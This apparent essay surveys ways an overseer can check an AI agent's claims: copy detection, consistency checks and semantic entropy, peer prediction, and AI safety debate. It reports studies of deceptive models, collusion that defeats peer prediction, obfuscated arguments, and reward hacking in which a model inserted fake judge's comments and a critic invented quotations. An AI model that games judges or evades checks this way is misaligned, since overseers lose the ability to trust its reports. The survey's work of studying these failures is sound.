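Websites seldom have a recorded reliability rating, so computer scientists developed "truth discovery" algorithms, which estimate the reliability of sites and the truth of their claims together. These algorithms assume that trustworthy sites provide true information, and that information is probably true if many trustworthy sites provide it. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024) traces this assumption to a 2007 paper. Copying can mislead the algorithms, because sites that repeat one another's errors will seem to confirm one another and so look trustworthy.

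Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava illustrate the problem in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) with five websites that list the employers of five researchers. One site is right about all five. Another is often wrong, and two more copy from it and add some errors of their own. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers. Ignoring the two copiers makes the vote right about four researchers and leaves the fifth undecided. Giving more weight to the more accurate sites then settles the fifth correctly.

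The algorithm detects copying the way a teacher detects cheating on a multiple-choice test. Two good pupils working independently will share many right answers but few wrong ones. Suppose each site gets a fifth of its facts wrong, each question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier copies half its entries. Two independent sites give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2² ÷ 10 = 0.004. If one copies from the other, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.102. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 25. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.125, and a disagreement halves them. Two shared mistakes raise the probability of copying from 10% to about 99%.

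To do this, the algorithm must know which answers are wrong, which is what it is trying to find out. It starts with default values for the error and copying rates, then alternates between estimating the truth and estimating who copies until the results settle. It also needs many questions that both sites have answered. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), add that a copier may take only part of another site's content or update it late, and that a slow but independent site may look like a copier.

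The method therefore suits lasting facts, such as Harlow's address in a dozen business directories. For last night's flood, it has only one shared answer to a yes-or-no question to work with. But an overseer could run it in advance on the archives of the paper and the newsletter to estimate how often one copies the other, instead of guessing that it happens half the time.

### Reworded copies and over-correction

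For a single news story, software can look for copies by comparing the texts. Metales and colleagues measured how many five-word sequences two articles share. This method caught 92% of reprints that had lost their agency credit, first line and final third, but none of 600 articles that language models had reworded.

They then tried a different test, which looks for names, dates, numbers and quotations in the later article that the earlier one lacks. A second reporter on the scene usually finds another witness or another figure, while a rewriting model has only the original to work from. The test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on the model, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. It caught only 17% of the cases in which human-written articles shared a source, because journalists who rework a press release usually add details of their own.

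Detecting copies is especially important when a language model weighs the evidence. Phi4, a small model, accepted 21% of false claims about invented people after one report and 90% after three identical reports under different outlets' names. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one story made no significant difference. Removing the copies worked better. In a test that inserted claims into real articles, phi4 accepted 67% of false claims when it saw every reworded copy and 14% when it saw only one article from each group of detected copies. But when two sources had agreed on a false story without copying each other's text, filtering only reduced acceptance from 62% to 61%.

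Newer models are better at following an instruction to count each source once, but following it can also be a mistake. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports, three from each of two sources, and calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth. The number falls as their errors become more correlated, from 3 at a correlation of 0 to about 1.7 at 0.3 and 1.3 at 0.6, and reaches 1 only when the reports are copies. At a correlation of 0, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol applied the count-once rule correctly in all 744 cases, which moved their answers further from the true probability because the rule discarded good evidence. If two newspapers with the same owner each sent a reporter to the warehouse, an overseer who counts them as one source loses a real confirmation.

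## The case for testing whether the models' answers hold together

Web searches and corroboration both need outside sources, and some claims have none. If nobody has written about the flood at Harlow Fasteners, the overseer has only the agent's word for it. But the overseer can still question the agent, much as detectives question a witness whose story no one else can confirm. Witnesses who saw a flood usually give the same account days later, while those who made it up have to remember what they said and may change the night it happened or the door the water came through.

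A consistency check applies this idea to AI models, and in one respect it suits them better than people. A human liar can rehearse a story, but a language model starts each new conversation with no memory of the last one unless someone supplies it, so it can't keep an invention consistent by remembering it. Suppose the overseer gives ten fresh copies of the purchasing agent the same emails and files, but not the earlier report, and asks each why the parts are late. If the files contain a message about a flood, all ten should mention it. If the files contain nothing on the subject, any copy that gives a reason has to make it up without being able to coordinate with the others.

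A program can run a consistency check in seconds. The check also works on questions that no human can answer, which makes it attractive to researchers who expect models to surpass their overseers.

### Asking the same question again

The best-known check of this kind comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect "confabulations", meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An answer is arbitrary if an irrelevant detail can change it, such as the random numbers a program uses to pick each word. In their example, a model repeatedly asked the same question about the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right target, a protein variant called KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*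 repeats a common explanation, that training rewards fluent answers more than admissions of ignorance.

Simply comparing the wording of the answers would produce false alarms, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore sort the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model judges. The simpler version of their score, semantic entropy, is

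semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the answers that fall into a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. The full version also takes account of how probable the model considered each answer, but it performs about the same.

Suppose that six of the ten copies blame a flood, three blame a broken-down lorry and one blames customs. Then

semantic entropy = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

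The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms.

| How ten answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| All different | 2.30 |

The score is 0 for ten identical answers even if all ten are wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues measured how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed from the wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models, such as LLaMA 2, are now old.

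The method also works on longer texts. The researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims from them. For each claim, a program wrote questions that the claim would answer, collected three fresh answers to each question, and measured how closely they agreed with the claim. An overseer could check an agent's report the same way, turning "the warehouse flooded last night" into "What happened at Harlow's warehouse last night?"

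Some disagreements are harmless. When a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in some answers and to 1 October 1998 in others, the program counted these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer. An honest agent could also fail the test. If the supplier's email mentions a flood but not its depth, and the overseer asks how deep the water was, the copies may guess different depths even though the flood is real.

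Repeated questioning mainly tests the basis of a claim. Widely scattered answers suggest that the agent had no firm basis for the claim, though it may still be true. Consistent answers show only that something leads the agent to the same answer each time. That could be an email, a fact from the model's training, or a popular misconception. It could also be that one answer is the most obvious, so ten copies of the agent with no information might all write "bad weather" in a box marked "reason for delay". Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with systematic errors or lies.

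### Checking answers against logic

Repeating one question can miss contradictions between the answers to different questions. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, set out a general way to look for them. Some questions are related in ways that constrain their correct answers, and anyone can test whether a model's answers meet those constraints without knowing the correct answers. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without getting through the group stage, so to be consistent, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 tournament must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group.

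The simplest rule of this kind is that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must add up to 100%. Suppose the agent says there is an 80% chance that the warehouse flooded, and in a separate conversation says there is a 45% chance that it did not. These add up to 125%, so whatever the right probability is, at least one of the two figures is off by 12.5 percentage points or more.

Fluri and colleagues applied such rules to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program. Rotating a chessboard doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. But Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20% of 200,000 such positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of them, on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Even a beginner can tell that at least one of two differing evaluations is wrong, although no human could have said which.

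Language models did worse. GPT-4 predicted that some sporting records would get worse from one year to the next, which is impossible. When asked to decide on bail, GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes denied it to a defendant but granted it after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes this crude. Leela also became more consistent when it searched more, but eight times as much searching reduced its contradictions only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

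A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Consistent answers prove much less, because the checker can try only a few of the possible questions. The choice of questions matters a great deal. A program that searched for chess positions that exposed contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. If an agent reports a flood, an overseer might ask it when the water arrived, when the last lorry left and where the night shift was, because these answers constrain one another. But if the agent got the flood from a false email, it can infer its other answers correctly from that email and pass every test.

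Language models may also be better than human liars at keeping a long story consistent, because they write each sentence with the previous ones in view. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured semantic entropy on false claims in long answers from four small Qwen3 models. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in each run of false claims, which made the later ones look more trustworthy. There were also nearly four times as many later ones as first ones. It may help to ask a fresh copy of the model about each claim without showing it the rest of the report, so that it has no earlier invention to build on.

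### When the wrong answer stays the same

All of these checks rely on a model's answers varying when it lacks the relevant knowledge. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant removes much of this variation. The researchers tested five small open models on 22,267 factual questions, before and after that training, and counted the wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. Training increased these confident errors 10- to 35-fold. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768.

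One proposed explanation for confident errors is the way developers teach models to prefer some answers to others. A common method, direct preference optimisation, shows the model pairs of answers and rewards it for making the better one more probable than the worse one. Widening the gap always brings some further reward, even when the question is about something the model doesn't know. In one family of models whose developers published every stage of training, confident errors rose from 63 in the raw model to 258 after it had learned from example answers, 621 after preference training, and 852 after a last stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Capping the gap during long preference training reduced confident errors by up to 35%.

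The researchers then took a sample of 1,000 confident errors and asked two of the trained models the same questions ten more times. At an ordinary level of randomness, 68% of the errors in Mistral-7B and 72% of those in Qwen3-8B persisted. Increasing the randomness lowered these figures to 44% and 50%, but mostly by producing other wrong answers. The right answer appeared in only about one reply in nine.

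When the models were nearly certain of an answer, agreement across ten samples barely helped tell whether it was right, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B (0.5 is chance). Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on raw models but only 0.51 on trained ones.

The first of these tests is hard by design because it leaves out every answer about which the model was visibly unsure, and repeated sampling is good at catching those. A measure of the model's remaining uncertainty, taken from inside the network, did somewhat better on the same answers, at 0.69 and 0.73. The models are also much smaller than those companies use as agents. Still, an overseer most needs help with confident errors, because uncertain ones are easier to notice.

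### What agreement is still worth

Ding (2026) studied larger models in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, using 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition. The participants collected 50 answers to each question, and Ding compared how often the most common answer appeared with whether it was right.

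The largest model, gpt-4.1, was the most consistent on the multiple-choice questions. In 77% of its results there, at least 80% of the 50 answers were the same, and that shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of its results, and the shared answer was wrong in 36% of those cases. These models date from 2025, but a smaller check on newer Claude models, with 48 questions and ten answers to each, had similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 answered more consistently than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its consistency was a less reliable sign that an answer was correct.

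Applying the odds formula to these results shows how strongly agreement supports an answer. The factor in the last column is the odds that an answer is right when agreement is high, divided by the odds that it is right in general.

| Model | Right overall | Right when at least 80% of answers agree | High agreement multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| gpt-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
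| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 80% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 64% | 1.3 |

If agreement were as strong evidence for news from a warehouse as it was for gpt-4.1's exam answers, ten matching replies would raise the overseer's estimate from 47% to about 51%. By comparison, each independent report of a flood from a fairly good source multiplied the odds by 8.

But answers with more agreement were more likely to be right in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test that Ding examined. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed the data, added five open models, and found AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.85. These are well above the near-chance figures in *The Alignment Paradox*, as expected when the test includes uncertain answers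 as well as confident ones.

Disagreement is also more informative to an overseer than agreement. The figures for gpt-4.1 imply that when fewer than 80% of its answers matched, the most common one was right only about a third of the time. Such disagreement lowers the odds that the answer is right by more than high agreement raises them. Ding suggests saving computing time by sampling only until the answers settle, which gave the same accuracy with 60% fewer samples.

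Some of the agreement in these tests had little to do with the subject of the question. When Ding shuffled the four options, gpt-4.1's most common answer kept the same content for only 56% of the questions. Both models tested this way also chose option D too rarely, regardless of its content. Option order may also affect a warehouse report, for example if a form lists "flood" first among the reasons for a delay. An overseer who always uses that form could get the same answer ten times because the agent tends to tick the first box, and mistake the repetition for confirmation.

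Asking more times does not solve the problem. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested whether wrong answers agree only because a model tends towards a particular wrong answer on each question. They estimated these tendencies from some runs, simulated independent answers with the same tendencies, and compared the results with other runs. For gpt-4.1 and its smaller versions, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among wrong answers on the multiple-choice questions and 59% to 78% on the mathematics. For the five open models, it reproduced nearly all of it. To the extent that this explanation is right, a hundredth sample mostly measures the model's tendency more precisely and provides little evidence about whether the answer it tends towards is correct.

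On easier questions, the answers a model gives consistently are mostly right, but majority voting then has few errors to correct. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 75 of 77 questions from the American law school admission test correctly at the first attempt, and taking the majority of five answers changed nothing. On the few questions the leading models got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer all five times.

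### Rewarding reports that predict other reports

So far, the overseer has questioned one model at a time. When several agents each know something about the event, the overseer can score each agent's report by how much it helps predict the others' reports. This method, called peer prediction, is meant to reward honest reports when nobody has the correct answers to check them against. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) trace it to a 2005 paper by Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser.

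Intuitively, people who have looked at the same thing can predict what each other will say about it. If one agent has learned that a warehouse flooded, its report, unlike a randomly invented one, should make it easier to guess what another well-informed agent will say.

Each round involves a source, whose report the overseer wants to score, and a target, whose report somebody tries to predict. The predictor, which the literature calls the expert, states how probable the target's answer is before and after seeing the source's answer. The source's score is

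score = ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

In the corroboration example, the warehouse floods with probability 0.2, and each agent hears of a flood with probability 0.8 if there was one and 0.1 if there wasn't. The expert expects the target to report a flood with probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24. If the source reports a flood, that probability rises to 0.57. If the target also reports one, the source's score is ln 0.57 − ln 0.24, or about 0.86.

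| Source reports | Target reports | Source's score |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | Flood | +0.86 |
| Flood | No flood | −0.56 |
| No flood | Flood | −0.56 |
| No flood | No flood | +0.13 |

An agent that has heard of a flood scores 0.24 on average for saying so and −0.26 for denying it. An agent that has heard nothing scores 0.03 on average for saying so and −0.37 for inventing a flood. The honest report scores higher in both cases, and the overseer never needs to find out what happened at the warehouse.

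### What the theorem promises

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) states this as a general theorem for language models, building on earlier work by Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu. If all the other participants answer honestly and the experts state their real probabilities, no participant can raise its expected score by lying. Game theorists call such a situation an equilibrium, and by the theorem, no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score.

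The second part matters because peer prediction also has equilibria in which nobody conveys any information. Suppose every agent always reports "no flood", whatever it has heard. The expert can predict every report perfectly without help, so every score is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0. An agent that starts telling the truth gains nothing, because its report can't improve a perfect prediction. This is therefore an equilibrium, but the agents score less than they would if all were honest, which is about 0.08 on average in this example.

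A cruder rule, under which the overseer awards one point whenever two reports match, makes the uninformative equilibrium the highest-scoring. Honest agents match 79% of the time, while agents that always say "no flood" match every time. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues describe one remedy, which also subtracts a point when an agent's answer to one question matches another agent's answer to a different question. Agents that give the same answer to every question then gain and lose equally, so they score zero.

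The theorem rests on assumptions that may fail in practice. It assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. Qiu and colleagues call this unrealistic and prove that the theorem holds approximately without it if the pool of participants and experts is large and varied enough and the differences between their beliefs are bounded. The theorem also assumes that participants care about their average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues point out that someone who gets a bonus only for scoring above a threshold may do better by gambling on a rare answer. The theorem covers only one participant deceiving alone, so it gives no protection against several that plan their lies together.

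Even when every assumption holds, the theorem guarantees only that agents report what they believe. If two agents have read the same email from Harlow's manager falsely reporting a flood, each agent's honest report predicts the other's very well, and both agents earn high scores for a false claim.

### A tiny model as the expert

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions in 85 fields, using known answers only to check the results. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert that supplied the probabilities had only 135 million parameters and no special training. The result was better than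 when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly.

Surprisingly, even such a weak expert is enough. Judges who assessed answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. Testimony makes little difference to a juror who can work out most of the answer alone, but a juror who is out of their depth has to rely on it. Honest testimony then helps a lot and misleading testimony does a lot of damage, so the scores separate honest informants from deceptive ones more clearly.

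The training result is encouraging for developers, who can average over thousands of questions, but single verdicts are less reliable. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same questions, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of them, depending on the models. Even with the best pairing of models, an overseer making one decision about one warehouse would be wrong almost a fifth of the time.

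The method can also reward deception if enough participants deceive. With four participants and an expert about their size, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored better when two of the four were deceiving, but results were mixed with three.

The results varied even more between subjects. Scores rose with accuracy in biology (a correlation of 0.82), mathematics (0.80) and physics (0.75), but showed no relationship with it in the humanities (0.02). In general knowledge the correlation was −0.56, so higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. This is a strong reason not to use the method on claims like the flood. A weak expert can learn something from a chain of reasoning about physics, but the claim that the warehouse flooded offers no reasoning to follow.

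### When the majority is wrong

Majority voting fails when most participants share a mistake. The Surprisingly Popular rule, which Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published in 2017, can sometimes find the right answer then. Each participant gives an answer and predicts what percentage of the others will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than the participants predicted. Suppose 60 of 100 people who live near the warehouse say that it stayed dry, and 40 say that it flooded. Those who say it stayed dry assume that nearly everyone agrees, and on average predict that 10% will say it flooded. Those who say it flooded drove past and saw the water, but they know that few others did, and on average predict 30%. The average prediction is therefore 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%. The actual share is 40%, so the rule selects "flooded", against the majority.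 It works because people who know an uncommon fact often know that it is uncommon. If nobody drove past, or if all the participants are language models with the same misconception, there is no informed minority whose answer the rule could select.

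## The case for letting two AI systems argue before a judge

Votes and consistency checks compare answers without examining the reasons for them. An overseer can ask an agent for its reasons, but a capable agent can write a persuasive explanation for a false answer. Debate adds a second, equally capable AI system that wins by showing the judge what is wrong with the explanation.

The main argument for debate is that lies are hard to keep up under questioning. A false statement conflicts with many true ones, so a debater defending it has to keep inventing more falsehoods. The honest opponent needs to expose only one of them, and can choose the one the judge will find easiest to check.

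Suppose Harlow Fasteners' warehouse actually stayed dry. The two systems, which researchers usually call Alice and Bob, have both read the purchasing agent's files. Alice argues that the warehouse flooded, and Bob argues that it didn't. Bob produces a photograph of a dry loading bay and says a driver took it this morning. Alice has to explain this away, so it replies that the photograph is a month old. Bob then points to a pallet in the foreground with a dated dispatch label. The overseer enlarges the photograph and sees today's date on the label.

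If the photograph is genuine, that settles the matter. The overseer only had to read a label and didn't need to know anything about floods or warehouses. Alice could have said instead that someone had mopped the floor, but Bob would have pointed to the dry cardboard boxes standing on it.

### The rules

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic procedure. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper says only experiments can confirm.

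"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side can add nothing that might change the judge's mind. Each statement must answer the one before it, and a debater that switches to a new argument loses, so the two never compare beaches or hotels. This keeps the debate short even when a full comparison would be very long.

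Debate is mainly meant for training. A developer would run many debates and reward the winners, and if honest debaters usually win, the models should learn to be honest. The trained model could then answer questions without a debate.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With randomly chosen pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, but couldn't alter them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name its false digit in advance, so much of the benefit came from making it commit to one.

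### Why a short debate can settle a long question

The theoretical case comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that works in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can solve the problems in a class called P. If one AI system supplies a solution, the judge can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. If an opponent may reply, Alice can win when

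there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, H(question, x, y) = 1

where H is the judge's verdict and 1 means that Alice wins. Theorists believe that this covers more problems than NP, and that each further exchange adds more. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

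Counting primes shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but suppose Alice says 78,500. Alice must then give a separate count for each half of the range. If it gives the correct figure of 41,538 for the lower half, it has to give 36,962 for the upper half, which is two too many. Bob points to the upper half, Alice splits that in two, and they repeat this until they are arguing about a single number, which takes at most 20 halvings. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and test whether the final number is prime.

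The judge can also skip most of the transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step that doesn't follow. For a computation with s elementary steps, the judge has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits, which are the pointer and the three values in the disputed step. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits.

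### Arguments whose mistake nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the error. The complexity argument assumes that he does, because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes what can go wrong when their computing power is limited. Suppose a number is the product of two very large secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it is not prime. Alice nevertheless argues that it is prime by dividing the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claiming that none of them contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and no known method is fast enough. He can only guess, and the debate will probably move to a range in which Alice is right.

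Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also arisen in experiments with debate. One remedy is to make the debaters write out their whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that the honest side can then win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs to consult a human only a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. But writing out every step of a long argument takes a lot of work, which the original proposal was designed to avoid.

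Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, avoids writing out the whole argument by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how probable each one is, and doesn't have to find a false one. Alice then picks one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim Alice picked until they reach one that a human can judge directly. Alice is rewarded in proportion to Bob's error if the direction was right, and penalized if it was wrong.

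Suppose that Alice's argument needs ten claims to be true, that exactly one is false, and that neither debater can tell which. Bob says that one of the ten is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low. It gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten in which the claim is true and loses 0.9 in the other, so its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

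Bob has defeated the argument without locating the mistake.

Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob could give the same probabilities when all ten claims are true. Alice would then win every time, but only 0.1. To guarantee that an honest prover earns a worthwhile reward, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each of its parts has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. Their example of a more stable argument is that most studies of a drug found it effective, when two thirds did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. Evidence about a flood can be stable in the same way if it comes from several independent sources.

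An honest prover's expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters split a claim. With three splits, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/10,000 for the ten claims, so developers would need many more debates to learn anything from arguments like the second.

Stability matters only for recognising true claims. An honest Bob can defeat a false argument even if it is unstable, but the method will reject some true claims whose only supporting arguments are unstable. The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the researchers published a corrected version in July 2026. The proven limit on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. With ten parts, that factor is about a billion, so Alice would need to split claims into only a few parts at a time.

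The theorem concerns average rewards, so the judge may still get a single debate wrong. Debaters can also mislead even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can often win in several ways and choose the one that serves another purpose. For example, Bob could disprove the flood while including every true statement that favours a rival supplier.

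### Three tests with language models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a test of debate on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with known answers. A strong model solved each problem and argued for its solution. A critic, which was the same model in a different role, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison case, called consultancy, there was no critic.

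| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in judge's macro-F1 with a critic, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) |

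In the last two pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less itself after hearing a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of consultancies but only 16% to 31% of debates. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge and the judge tests what the critic says, but they caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule.

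Exchanges after the critic's first statement added almost nothing. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict after that statement as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. The theory behind debate relies on a long exchange to narrow the dispute, so these results support using an independent critic more than they support debate.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the debaters cooperate. Over up to five turns, the two models look for the crux, the premise or step that causes their disagreement, and may change sides. The test used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one was right. Two weaker models acted as judges.

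| Help given to the judge | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed sides | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from both models, with no discussion | 57.0% |
| Cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Debate scored about 50%, the same as tossing a coin, since one of the two answers was always right. Cooperation did better, but mostly because the models, rather than the judge, effectively made the decision. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge that the researchers examined almost always accepted their answer. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. With more capable judges, debate beat cooperation by about three points.

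Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest. They warn of "agreement traps", in which the models agree on a wrong answer, as they might after reading the same false email.

Both of these studies used debate to judge finished answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used it for training, as the original proposal intended. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model using rewards from an AI judge. The model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

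The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. They used the correct answers only to measure results. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the model learned to add fake judge's comments to its solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell from its peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the peak without a critic. The gain at the peak is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer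 without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Debate also let the critic exploit the judge. In early trials the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and shortening its answers, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made this weaker judge more reliable, so later exchanges may help more when the judge is weak. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble recognising persuasive falsehoods in subjects with less clear-cut answers than mathematics.

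### When the last question is about the world

A judge with enough time and skill could have worked out most of the answers in these tests from the questions alone. By contrast, nobody can find out whether a warehouse flooded last night by reasoning about the claim. A debate can reduce the claim to a smaller one, but someone still has to observe whether the smaller claim is true.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that debate works only if the debaters cannot fake the evidence they reveal, and that it cannot determine how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. The 2023 theory represents outside information as an "oracle", which can stand for human judgement, search results, or observations from a camera or sensor. Its theorems show how rarely the judge must consult the oracle, but they assume that it always answers.

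Some disputes end in a question that a person can answer. The 2025 paper describes a debate about a large change to a computer program. One debater claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the other denies it. Eventually they disagree only about which version of a software library is installed. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

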